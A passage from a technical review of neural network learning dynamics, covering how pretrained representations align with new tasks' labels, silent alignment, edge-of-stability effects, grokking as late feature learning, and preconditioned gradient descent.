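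Removing slow-to-learn features from the images eliminated the double descent, but the networks did worse on new images, which suggests that those features had been useful. A common stopping rule ends training when the validation error has not improved for a few epochs. At moderate noise levels, this rule stops at the first minimum and misses the later, lower one. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) likewise warns that early stopping may keep a model from reaching its best performance.

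## Does pretraining align a representation with a new task?

Pretraining usually aligns a network's hidden layers with a new task if that task resembles the one the network already learned. If the tasks are unrelated, pretraining can make alignment worse. Imani and colleagues found both effects by measuring label energy on the singular directions of trained hidden layers. When those layers stay fixed, a linear model trained on them learns faster if alignment is better, which follows from the convergence formula. There is weaker evidence that alignment also explains accuracy after fine-tuning.

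### Hidden layers before and after training

Imani and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the CT data and on two classes each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the depth, width, optimiser, batch size and activation function. After training, the last hidden layer was better aligned with the labels than either the raw inputs or the same layer at initialisation, on both training and test examples. This was also true of networks with linear activations, whose layers can't make two classes more separable.

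After training, alignment in networks with three hidden layers increased from each layer to the next. Before training, it decreased from layer to layer, probably because each random layer discards some information about the input. Deeper networks did not consistently end up better aligned, although the paper's abstract links depth to more alignment.

Raw MNIST pixels are already well aligned with the true labels, so Imani and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels. After 1,000 epochs, most of the energy of these labels lay on the top singular directions of the last hidden layer.

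Some of this alignment follows simply from fitting the labels. If the output weights w fit them exactly, the label energy on direction i equals σ_i²(v_i·w)², so the total energy on directions with singular values below τ is at most τ²‖w‖². With ‖w‖ = 10, for example, at most one unit of energy can lie below σ = 0.1. A network that has memorised shuffled labels with moderate output weights is therefore aligned with them, but this alignment doesn't help it label new images. Alignment with labels the network has never seen is more informative.

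### Three kinds of features that fit the same labels

Imani and colleagues described 1,000 CT examples in three ways, each with 1,024 features:

- the hidden layer of a trained ReLU network;
- the hidden layer of a trained radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to inputs near learned centres;
- dictionary learning, which represents each example as a combination of a few learned patterns and doesn't use the labels.

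The exact least-squares solution fitted the training data perfectly in all three cases, but gradient descent from zero weights reduced the error fastest on the ReLU features. The three models also had different test errors.

The alignment curves, which all start at a total label energy of 200, account for the difference in speed. The ReLU features had most of this energy on directions with σ of at least 8. The feature vectors have length at most one, so σ_max is at most about 32, and gradient descent with η = 1/σ_max² is guaranteed to remove 90% of the energy on those directions within about 18 steps. The dictionary learning curve fell quickly at small thresholds on σ, and the RBF curve was only somewhat better.

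The RBF network had also learned from the labels, so supervised training alone does not guarantee good alignment. Imani and colleagues say that this single experiment is not definitive.

### Related and unrelated tasks

To control how similar two tasks are, Imani and colleagues used "peaks" functions, which come from a 1997 paper by Caruana. There are six variables, A to F, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A peaks function uses three of them:

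P(A, B, C) = B if A > 0.5, and C otherwise

Choosing three of the six variables in order gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 functions. The network receives each variable as ten numbers measuring its closeness to 0.0, 0.1, …, 0.9, so the input has 60 features.

A linear model on these features can do little more than add up separate functions of the six variables. The peaks function above equals (B + C)/2 plus or minus (B − C)/2, where the sign depends on A. The first part accounts for half of the variance, and a linear model can fit it. The second part depends on A jointly with B and C, so the hidden layer has to construct it.

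Imani and colleagues trained a network with 60 hidden units on 10,000 examples of a source task such as P(A, B, C). They measured how well its hidden layer aligned with a related task on the same variables, such as P(B, A, C), and an unrelated task on the other three variables, such as P(E, D, F). Averaged over ten runs, the trained hidden layer was better aligned with the source and related tasks than the original inputs were. It was less aligned with the unrelated task than both the inputs and the untrained hidden layer were.

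The label vectors of related tasks can be similar. The correlation between P(A, B, C) and P(B, A, C) is 0.44, so 19% of the related task's label energy lies along the source labels. The unrelated task has zero correlation with P(A, B, C), but so does P(A, C, B), which combines the same two parts with the opposite sign. A hidden layer that expresses both parts strongly can therefore serve either task.

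Linear models were then trained on only 100 examples of each new task. On the related task, the pretrained features gave a long initial drop in loss, with small weights and a small gap between training and test error. On the unrelated task, the fast phase almost disappeared, the weights had to grow from the beginning, and the model did worse than one trained on the original inputs or on the untrained hidden layer.

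This is the cleanest of the transfer experiments because both new tasks use the same inputs and the same pretrained hidden layer. The singular values are therefore identical, and only the label energies can make one task's training loss fall faster than the other's. The experiment isolates the cause of the difference in test error less cleanly, because the noise-free targets also differ in how much of their variance the hidden layer can express.

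With three hidden layers, alignment with the source task again rose towards the output, but alignment with the related task did not. The last layers had specialised in the source task, so an earlier layer may be best for a new task.

### From ImageNet to CIFAR

Networks pretrained on ImageNet gave similar results on photographs. Imani and colleagues measured the alignment of the last hidden layers of VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet101 on 1,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Pretraining raised alignment considerably in all three networks. The untrained networks were very poorly aligned, especially the deeper ones.

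The ResNet101 features were also better aligned than RBF features and two kinds of hand-designed image features, SIFT and HOG. Linear models trained fastest on the ResNet101 features and made the fewest test errors, with both the squared loss and the logistic loss.

In another experiment, Imani and colleagues varied how similar the pretraining task was to the new one. They pretrained two networks, ResNet18 and a vision transformer called T2T-ViT, on either the 449 natural or the 551 artificial classes of ImageNet. They then fine-tuned each network on either the six natural classes of CIFAR-10 (such as cats and frogs) or the four artificial ones (such as trucks and ships). The table gives the test accuracy.

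| Network | Pretraining classes | Natural CIFAR-10 classes | Artificial CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Natural | 94.55% | 95.70% |
| ResNet18 | Artificial | 90.49% | 97.14% |
| T2T-ViT | Natural | 84.33% | 91.00% |
| T2T-ViT | Artificial | 83.10% | 92.80% |

Pretraining on the matching classes gave the better result in all four comparisons. For ResNet18, pretraining on the wrong kind of class raised the error rate from 5.5% to 9.5% on natural images and from 2.9% to 4.3% on artificial ones. Each pretraining set gave better results on its own kind of target, so the difference can't be due to one set being larger or better overall.

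Matching classes also gave higher alignment in each of the last four hidden layers, on average over 21 two-class tasks. This was true at every threshold for ResNet18, where the difference was greatest near the output, and over a wide range of thresholds for T2T-ViT.

### Pretraining on random labels

Office-31 contains photographs of 31 kinds of office object in three sets: product images from Amazon, webcam pictures and DSLR pictures. Imani and colleagues took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on one set with random labels, and then fine-tuned it on another set with true labels. The table gives the final test accuracy.

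| Fine-tuned and tested on | No random labels | Random labels on DSLR | Random labels on Webcam | Random labels on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLR | 88.0% | – | 30.7% | 4.7% |
| Webcam | 92.5% | 70.3% | – | 4.6% |
| Amazon | 82.7% | 65.6% | 47.3% | – |

Guessing would give about 3% accuracy, so training on randomly labeled Amazon images destroyed almost everything useful that the network had learned from ImageNet. Alignment with the new labels, measured before fine-tuning, also fell in all six cases. Like accuracy, it fell most after training on Amazon and least after training on DSLR. But Amazon is the largest set and DSLR the smallest. Each network trained on random labels for 500 epochs, so the Amazon networks received the largest number of harmful updates, which could have reduced alignment and accuracy independently.

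Pretraining on random labels can speed up or slow down learning on a new task. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pretrained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 different images. In one setup, it learned the new labels faster than a network with no pretraining, whether those labels were real or random. With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, it learned them more slowly. In both setups, its final test accuracy on real labels was lower than that of the network with no pretraining.

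Maennel and colleagues scaled the weights back to their initial size before fine-tuning, so larger weights alone don't explain the faster learning. They trace part of the speedup to the first layer. For normally distributed inputs, they prove that after training on random labels, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights has the same principal directions as that of the inputs. These directions don't depend on the labels, so they can be useful for any task on similar images.

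Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their starting points. A network with random weights can gain from learning the statistics of its inputs, while the ImageNet network already had good features that it could lose.

Maennel and colleagues attribute the slower learning to ReLU units becoming inactive in the later layers. An inactive unit produces a column of zeros in Φ, so losing many units can also reduce the label energy that a linear model can fit. Imani and colleagues object that input statistics alone can't explain why training on one peaks task hurts another with the same inputs.

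### How much does alignment explain?

In the photograph experiments, alignment and accuracy are correlated, but task similarity could cause both. A network pretrained on animals may have better features for animals in many ways besides alignment. To test whether alignment itself affects accuracy, an experiment would have to change alignment while leaving the rest of the representation unchanged.

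The measurements also don't match the fine-tuning task exactly. Imani and colleagues measured alignment on pairs of classes, but the fine-tuned networks had to distinguish four, six or 31 classes at once. The top singular directions for images of cats and dogs may not be the top ones for all six kinds of animal. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so the alignment measured beforehand, which Chou and colleagues call a snapshot, may not hold as training proceeds.

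The last hidden layer captures only part of what fine-tuning can use. *More Than a Toy* (2022) compares three ways to adapt an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to CIFAR-10. Linear regression on the last layer had a test error of 14.0%. Regression with the network's NTK, which uses the gradients with respect to all the weights, had an error of 6.7%, much closer to the 4.3% from full fine-tuning.

That paper also tests the role of alignment in the NTK. On CIFAR-10, pretraining a ResNet-18 helped because it aligned the labels better with the kernel's top directions. The label energy beyond the i-th direction fell as i^(−0.07) before pretraining and as i^(−0.18) after it. Pretraining did not reduce the number of important directions, since the eigenvalues fell more slowly after it, as i^(−1.27) compared with i^(−1.54) for the untrained network.

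With these exponents, halving the unfitted label energy takes about 36,000 times as many directions for the untrained kernel and 46 times as many for the pretrained one. If the same power laws governed training time, halving the loss would take about ten million times as many steps with the untrained kernel and 130 times as many with the pretrained one. In the paper's measurements, doubling the number of training images cut the test error by 4% with the untrained kernel and by 11% with the pretrained one.

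*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) separates the effects of eigenvalues and alignment more directly, using recordings of brain activity as the targets. It takes the eigenvalues and alignment from a trained and an untrained ResNet50 and calculates the prediction error for all four combinations. For IT, a higher visual area, the trained network's alignment gave a low error with either set of eigenvalues. Training made little difference for V1, an early visual area, so the benefit of pretraining on object labels depended on the new target.

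### Representations learned without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabeled data. For images, the network typically receives two altered copies of the same picture, called views, and learns to give them similar features. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (Luthra, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training, in which the representation keeps the r functions of the image that change least between views. For a balanced two-class task, let B be the share of the label energy that lies on these functions. If the views differ in colour, for example, B may be high for "smiling" and low for "blond hair".

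They tested this on 40 attributes of the CelebA faces, using several self-supervised encoders. For the best attributes, B was close to 1 at moderate r, while the average over all 40 was lower. The trained encoders exceeded untrained ones over a broad range of r. Attributes with a higher B also gave fewer errors when a simple classifier assigned each image to the nearest class average, computed from m labelled examples per class. The theory bounds this error by

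1 − B + (r − B)/m + (1 − B)/(1 − B + 2mB)

With r = 10 and m = 100, the bound is 19% for B = 0.9. For B = 0.5 it is 60%, which is worse than guessing and so gives no guarantee.

This is good evidence that pretraining without labels aligns a representation with some tasks and not others. It is not direct evidence about fast and slow phases, because Luthra and colleagues whiten the features, rescaling them so that every retained direction has the same variance. All the singular values are then equal, so gradient descent would fit every retained direction at the same speed. B indicates how much of the task a linear model can fit, but not how quickly gradient descent would fit it on the original features.

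*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) tracks features during pretraining. The variation within each class shrank along the axis that separates the classes, even when the total variation within classes stayed large. *Sharp Regret Bounds and a Task-Covariance Correction for Spectral Representation Learning* (2026) explains why no set of retained directions suits every family of tasks. In its simulations, the tasks favour some directions over others to a fixed degree, and the loss from using the standard features grows as the favoured directions rotate from those the features retain to those they discard.

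### Language models

In their work on distribution shift, Imani and colleagues found that label energy was less concentrated in language features than in image features. They counted how many of the top directions were needed to capture more than 99% of the fittable label energy. For ResNet-18 features on three image tasks, the count was between 2 and 7 out of 513. For features from BERT, an early language model, it was 40 out of 769 for telling world news from sports news and 231 out of 769 for classifying the sentiment of sentences. They didn't test an untrained BERT, so the BERT counts don't show how much of the alignment comes from pretraining.

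*Layer by Layer* (2025) tested the layers of three language models on a large set of text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer, often one near the middle, did better than the final layer, with average gains of 2% to 16%. The paper measured performance rather than alignment, but its finding fits the peaks result that later layers can specialise in the source task.

The directions in which a language model's features vary most can also be the wrong ones for predicting a new target. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) used language-model features to predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. A small set of directions was enough for this prediction, but they did not match the features' top principal components. Gradient descent on a linear model would therefore fit some directions in its fast phase that matter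 less for this target.

Work on fine-tuning gives only indirect evidence. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) finds that fine-tuning preserves the leading singular vectors of pretrained weight matrices, but these vectors differ from the singular directions of the features. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with BERT-small and 1,024 film reviews, kernel-target alignment rose during fine-tuning, so pretraining had not produced all of the alignment.

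*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* includes alignment in its theory through a stopping rule that depends on the distance between the pretrained model's function and the target function. Differences along directions with small eigenvalues add more to this distance, so pretraining helps most when the remaining error is small and lies along directions with large eigenvalues. The paper's experiments did not measure alignment.

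### Using alignment when the new data have no labels

Imani and colleagues also turned label alignment into a training method for a new dataset that has no labels. If all the fittable energy lies on the first k directions, the regression loss on every later direction is just σ_i²(v_i·w)². This term penalises any predictions along weak directions, and it doesn't contain the labels. It is therefore possible to calculate the same penalty for the new dataset. Their method, label alignment regression, minimises

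‖Φw − y‖² − Σ_{i>k} σ_i²(v_i·w)² + λ Σ_{i>k′} σ′_i²(v′_i·w)²

where the primes mark quantities from the unlabeled dataset, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. The middle term removes the original dataset's own penalty.

Suppose the data form an elongated cloud in two dimensions, the classes separate along its long axis, and the new dataset is the same cloud rotated by 45 degrees. With k = k′ = 1, the method rotates the boundary to match and classifies almost all the new points correctly. But unlabeled data can't show which end of the axis belongs to which class, so the method takes this from the original dataset. If the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, the method swaps the classes.

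Imani and colleagues tested label alignment regression on all 45 pairs of digits, training on labelled MNIST images and testing on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. Its average accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary linear regression and 86.7% for a neural network trained to make the two datasets indistinguishable in its hidden layer. When the training set contained only a tenth of the usual examples of one digit, label alignment regression reached 82.7%, while the network fell to 47.3%. The network did better in the opposite direction, from USPS to MNIST (83.9% against 82.0%).

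After training on English, the method classified sentiment from BERT features with the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on seven of nine other languages. On Chinese, it scored 65, while ordinary regression scored 4. These scores are hard to interpret without the class proportions, because labelling every sentence positive would give an F1 score of 67 if half the sentences were positive.

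The method also needs some labels in practice, since Imani and colleagues used 100 labelled examples from the new dataset to choose its settings. *A Strategy for Label Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the method from linear models to deep networks.

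## What changes when the features move during training?

When training changes a network's features, it also changes how fast the network learns each pattern. From small initial weights, learning starts slowly and speeds up as the network builds the features that the labels need. The loss can therefore plateau for a long time and then drop suddenly, which cannot happen with fixed features and small steps. The kernel matrix also becomes more aligned with the labels, so label energies measured at initialisation gradually go out of date.

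### One mode of a two-layer linear network

The simplest network with moving features is a linear network with two trainable weight matrices. It can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because each matrix multiplies the other's gradient. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves this case for whitened inputs, on which a linear model with fixed features has no slow phase.

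The singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and targets splits the task into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the input features to a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s is the strength that the network has to reach. Let a and b be the strengths of one mode in the first and second layers. The network's strength is u = ab, and this mode adds (s − ab)²/2 to the loss. With small steps, and time measured in units set by the learning rate, gradient descent gives

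da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal. Then u = a², and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

With a single layer of weights, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, which is largest at the start. Here growth is slow at first because u is small, fastest at u = s/2, and slow again near u = s. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s/(1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Starting from a small strength u₀, the network reaches half the target at

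t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s)

It takes about twice as long, (1/s) ln(s/u₀), to come within u₀ of the target. If u₀ is exactly zero, learning never starts.

The NTK eigenvalue for this mode is a² + b² = 2u, so the error shrinks at a rate equal to the current eigenvalue, as in the fixed-feature regime. But here the eigenvalue grows from 2u₀ to 2s during training. Near the end it is almost constant, so the error decays exponentially.

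### Plateaus between modes

Suppose two modes have strengths 3 and 1, carry 90% and 10% of the initial loss, and both start at u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The table compares the two-layer network with a linear model on the same whitened inputs. The linear model's speed depends on the scale of its features, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

| Time | Loss left, two trained layers | Loss left, fixed features |
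|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 14% |
| 2 | 91% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 2.1% | 0.00008% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.00001% |

The stronger mode reaches half its target at t = 2.5 and the weaker one at t = 6.9. Between those times, the loss stays near 10%. The weaker mode grows exponentially during this plateau, but it starts so small that its growth barely changes the loss. In a slow phase with fixed features, the remaining error instead shrinks by the same fraction at every step. A flat training curve is therefore weaker evidence that the remaining error will be slow to remove when the features move than when they are fixed.

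The labels now also affect how quickly each error shrinks. In the two-layer network, a mode that is three times as strong in the labels grows three times as fast, even though the inputs vary equally in every direction.

Adding layers lengthens the wait. Halving σ, the standard deviation of the initial weights, delays a mode by only about 0.7/s in a two-layer network. With L ≥ 3 layers, the wait is proportional to σ^(−(L−2)), so halving σ doubles the wait for three layers and quadruples it for four.

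### When the modes stay separate

The exact solution assumes that each layer's initial singular vectors are aligned with those of the next layer and with the task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that, for three or more square layers and the squared loss, layers can stay aligned throughout training only if a single set of axes describes both the inputs' principal directions and the input patterns of the modes. A network that learns to reproduce its own input meets this condition. Multi-class classification generally doesn't, and convolutional layers can't become aligned if there are enough training examples.

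A network with one output can stay aligned on any dataset it can fit, but it has only one mode, so it cannot show a sequence of modes. The staircase of plateaus is therefore an idealisation for most real tasks. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, by Braun, Dominé and colleagues, extends the exact solutions to networks whose initial weights already contain knowledge of another task, and also gives formulas for the changing NTK.

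### The kernel can turn before the loss falls

The network's features already change during the initial wait. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) calls this "silent alignment" because the kernel becomes more aligned with the labels while the loss is still high.

Their main example is a two-layer linear network f(x) = a·Wx, where a now stands for the vector of outgoing weights. The inputs are whitened, and the labels are sβ·x for some unit vector β. The NTK is

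K(x, x′) = |a|² x·x′ + (Wx)·(Wx′)

The first term treats all input directions alike. The second can favour some of them, depending on W. While the predictions are close to zero, the weights follow

da/dt = sWβ and dW/dt = saβᵀ

so W grows only along β. This growth is exponential, and it soon outweighs the random initial entries of W. The matrix is then close to aβᵀ, and the kernel becomes

K(x, x′) = |a|² (x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′))

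The label direction now has twice the eigenvalue of every other direction. The kernel then grows without rotating further, and the loss falls.

Alignment takes a time of about 1/s regardless of the size of the initial weights, because it depends only on how much W has grown relative to its initial size. The loss falls substantially only once the predictions themselves are large, which takes a time proportional to ln(s/σ²)/s. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the delay between alignment and the drop in loss. Suppose that s = 1, σ² = 10⁻⁶, and a wide hidden layer has as many units as there are inputs. At t = 2, the eigenvalue along the labels is on average already 1.93 times the others, but the predictions have reached only 0.003% of their targets. They reach half of their targets at about t = 7.

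With 100 input directions, a factor of two raises the kernel-target alignment only from 0.10 to 0.20. In a linear network with L layers, the factor is L, so ten layers would raise the alignment to 0.71. Most of the acceleration in the two-layer example comes from the kernel's overall growth, which is about a millionfold.

Nonlinear networks showed the same order of events on whitened images. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel had aligned with the labels by about t = 50, but the loss only began to change at about t = 300. Kernel regression with the final NTK closely reproduced the trained network's predictions on test images, while regression with the initial NTK did not. A wide residual network trained on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images also aligned before its kernel started to grow.

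### Ordinary inputs blur the order

Without whitening, the first layer W initially turns towards Σβ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This vector overweights the directions in which the inputs vary most. If two input features have variances of 4 and 1 and the labels depend on both equally, W first points 14 degrees away from the stronger feature's axis. The correct direction is at 45 degrees, so W has to turn another 31 degrees while the loss is falling.

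Early feature learning is therefore biased like a linear model, since it first amplifies the part of the labels that lies on strong directions. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. With nearly whitened images, the alignment score settled quickly. With less whitening, it kept changing while the loss fell, and the final NTK approximated the network's predictions less accurately, though still much more accurately than the initial kernel did.

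### Large steps turn the kernel further

With fixed features, a step size η above a certain limit makes the error grow forever. A network whose features change during training can avoid this. The limit depends on the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For the squared loss, the sharpness is nearly the top eigenvalue of the NTK divided by n. Cohen and co-authors found in 2021 that the sharpness of many networks rises to 2/η during training and then fluctuates around that value, a state they called the edge of stability.

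Jiang and colleagues studied what this does to the eigenvectors of the kernel. Their theory covers a two-layer linear network with one output. Soon after training starts from small weights, its predictions on the n training examples have the form cv, where the number c is the strength of the second layer and the vector v comes from the first. The kernel matrix is

K = c²K_x + vvᵀ

where K_x is the kernel matrix of the raw inputs, with top eigenvalue λ₁. The sharpness is about c²λ₁/n. Training then goes through a cycle:

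1. As the network fits the labels, c grows until the sharpness reaches 2/η.
2. Above that value, the predictions along the top direction of K_x overshoot by more at each step.
3. When the error e along that direction is large, each step lowers c by about ηe²/(nc), while the overshooting makes v longer.
4. Once c is small enough, the sharpness is below 2/η and the oscillation dies out.

After the oscillation, the predictions roughly match the labels again, so cv ≈ y. This means v points along the labels, and since c is now smaller, v must be longer. The term vvᵀ therefore makes up a larger share of the kernel. Jiang and colleagues proved that ‖v‖²/c² is higher after such a cycle, assuming among other things that only one direction is unstable and that the loss ends no higher than it began.

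The formula also suggests that the ratio ‖v‖²/c² grows with the square of the step size η, since it is about ‖y‖²/c⁴ if the network fits the labels while c² stays near 2n/(ηλ₁). Suppose K_x has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and all the label energy lies on the second direction. The labels move to the top of the kernel's spectrum once the ratio exceeds 8. If one step size gives a ratio of 4, a step size 1.5 times as large gives 9, which is enough to move them there.

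In nonlinear networks, the measured alignment also rose mainly while sharpness was falling. The table adds up the changes in kernel-target alignment that Jiang and colleagues report for their two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Steps with falling sharpness | Change in alignment | Steps with rising sharpness | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 12 | +0.057 | 36 | −0.015 |
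| Vision transformer | 55 | +0.021 | 240 | −0.010 |

To test whether the reduction in sharpness helps cause the turn, Jiang and colleagues also changed the sharpness penalty directly. They used a "central flow", a smooth approximation to gradient descent that replaces the oscillations with a penalty on sharpness. The central flow reproduced the higher alignment at larger step sizes. When they removed the penalty partway through training, alignment was lower from then on than when they kept it. This is good evidence that the reduction in sharpness contributes to the turn, at least in full-batch training on small datasets.

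The result is compatible with the power law that Marreddy and Liu found throughout training, because that law leaves out the top few directions, which gain the most in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

Label noise can also move the features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that adds fresh random noise to the label at every step. Because the noise keeps changing, the network can't memorise it as it could a fixed wrong label. The noise makes the outgoing weights jitter, and each jitter tends to shorten the incoming weights by an amount proportional to η². As the incoming weights shrink, the network leaves the fixed-feature regime, and these weights then align with the true solution. As in the edge-of-stability analysis, the effect comes from a term in η² that gradient flow leaves out. On CIFAR-10,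 changing 5% to 20% of the labels at random in each batch improved a ResNet-18's test accuracy by around 1.5%.

### Grokking as late feature learning

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. Power and co-authors first reported it in 2022, in networks trained on small arithmetic tasks. Early on, some researchers attributed the delay to weight decay, a penalty that gradually shrinks the weights until the network reaches a simpler solution.

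Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that the network first fits the training data with its initial features, which are poorly aligned with the task, and learns better features only later. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer and the output

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(w_i·x), where φ(h) = h + εh²/2

The target is (β·x)²/2, which depends on a single direction β in a D-dimensional input space. ε controls how strongly the initial kernel expresses quadratic functions. The kernel's eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions and 2ε²/D² for quadratic ones. (The paper prints 2ε/D², but its formula for the kernel gives 2ε²/D². The two agree at ε = 1.) With D = 100 and ε = 1, the initial kernel expresses the target 50 times more weakly than a linear function. Regression with this kernel needs on the order of 5,000 examples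 to generalise, while a network that learns the direction β needs a number of examples proportional to D.

Between these two sample sizes, the network has enough data to generalise, but only if its features change. The scale α determines how soon they change. When α is large, tiny weight changes can fit the training data, so the features barely move at first. Increasing α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small α eliminated it. When α was extremely large, the final test loss was high because the network kept its initial kernel throughout training.

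This last result distinguishes grokking from the late improvement a linear model can make by fitting signal on weak directions. With fixed features, the initial kernel limits how much more training can help. In Kumar and colleagues' example, good test performance requires a different kernel.

They also found grokking without any weight decay, in both the polynomial task and modular arithmetic, while the weight norm was increasing, so shrinking weights can't be the general cause of grokking. They argue that large initial weights delay generalisation because such weights, like a large α, keep the features nearly fixed. Changing only the output scale made grokking disappear in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. But the role of weight norm is still not settled. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes a widespread correlation between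 weight norm and grokking but calls the causal relationship unclear.

Silent alignment and grokking differ in whether the features change before or after the network fits the training labels. In silent alignment, the initial weights are small, and the features change relatively quickly, before the predictions do. Grokking occurs with large weights or outputs, when the network fits the training labels first and its features change later.

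### Do the features wait until test accuracy rises?

Chou and colleagues tested whether feature learning starts late. They divided each network into an encoder, which produces the last hidden layer, and a readout, the final linear layer. If feature learning started only when test accuracy began to rise, the encoder's representation should stay the same until then.

They measure the representation by its critical dimension. To find it, they randomly project the hidden activations onto fewer and fewer dimensions and record the smallest number at which the classes are still linearly separable at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to separate. They track it for fully connected networks and transformers on three kinds of task: addition modulo 113, combining permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three unknown bits out of 40.

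The critical dimension fell gradually in every case. Before test accuracy started to rise, it had completed between roughly 20% and 80% of its total fall on training examples, and between 5% and 50% on test examples. Chou and colleagues concluded that the encoder learns throughout training, but more slowly than the readout adapts to the training examples.

For the readout, the evidence is the alignment between the labels and the last-layer NTK, which is the kernel matrix of the hidden activations. Before grokking, alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples. The difference peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100% and disappeared as test accuracy rose. The difference was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

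This second result is harder to interpret than the first. The last-layer NTK depends only on the hidden activations, so a gap between training and test alignment is a property of the encoder. The gap means that gradient descent on the readout would fit training labels more easily than test labels, but it isn't evidence that the readout weights caused the delay.

The critical-dimension result rules out a sudden switch from fixed to moving features in these tasks. It is weaker evidence against the account of Kumar and colleagues, in which α continuously changes the speed of feature learning and the features move at least a little for any finite α. A test-set change of only 5% before the rise is also close to what they would predict. The two groups mainly disagree about how much the early changes matter. Chou and colleagues also studied classification tasks, whereas the theory is most exact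 for polynomial regression.

Chou and colleagues have a stronger objection to one of the supporting examples. Earlier work had produced grokking on MNIST by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 images. The network ended at about 80% test accuracy, although a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST. Chou and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the hidden activations at different times in training. Its accuracy fell early on while the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse before test accuracy improved. With ordinary initial weights and more data, both the delay in test accuracy and the early decline in the representation disappeared. The example is therefore better evidence about an unusual training recipe than about how networks normally learn features.

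### A nonlinear model that returns to the linear law

The slow phase can persist when the features move. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) studies phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal w* from measurements (x·w*)², which omit the sign of x·w*. The model predicts (x·w)², so its gradient features, 2(x·w)x, change with w. The inputs are Gaussian, with variance λ_i ∝ i^(−a) along direction i, where a > 1.

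The loss depends on just two sums, u = Σ λ_i w_i w*_i and s = Σ λ_i w_i². The first measures overlap with the signal and the second the size of the predictions, and both equal 1 at the solution. Each component of the weights follows

dw_i/dt = 4λ_i(1 − 3s)w_i + 8λ_i u w*_i

Training has three phases:

- **Escape.** A random start has almost no overlap with the signal. The overlap grows exponentially and reaches a constant size in a time proportional to log d, where d is the number of input dimensions.
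- **Convergence of the two sums.** Both u and s approach 1, and the loss becomes small. Coming within ε of 1 takes a time of at most order ε^(−2a/(a−1)) log(1/ε).
- **Learning the tail.** The loss is already low, but most components of w on weak directions are still wrong. The model now corrects them one after another.

In the third phase, u and s are close to 1, and the equation simplifies to

dw_i/dt ≈ 8λ_i(w*_i − w_i)

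This is the law for fixed features, which applies here because the strong components of w have settled and the gradient features have almost stopped changing.

A steeper spectrum speeds up the escape and the convergence of the two sums, since a few directions account for most of the loss. But it later slows the recovery of the full signal, because the remaining directions have smaller variances. With a = 2 and 10,000 dimensions, the model needs about 1,000 units of time in the third phase to learn the first 100 directions. By then, the mean squared error of the weights has fallen by only 1.8%.

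Braun, Loureiro and colleagues proved these results for gradient flow with unlimited data and a single quadratic unit. They left open whether wider networks trained with finite steps go through the same phases.

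## Can a different optimiser or loss remove the slow phase?

A different optimiser can remove the slow phase when a linear model learns from fixed features. The data determine the singular values and label energies, but the factor 1 − ησ_i² is specific to plain gradient descent on the squared loss. Preconditioning, which rescales the gradient before each step, can give every direction the same factor. Momentum only shortens the slow phase, and the logistic loss adds its own. Learning weak directions sooner improves predictions only if those directions carry signal.

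### Dividing the gradient by the curvature

A preconditioned step compensates for the flatness of the loss along weak directions by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a matrix M:

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηM⁻¹Φᵀ(Φw_t − y)

The Levenberg–Marquardt method uses M = ΦᵀΦ + μI, where μ is a constant known as the damping. Each v_i is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue σ_i² + μ, so M⁻¹ divides the update along v_i by that number. Each step then multiplies the error along u_i by

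1 − ησ_i²/(σ_i² + μ)
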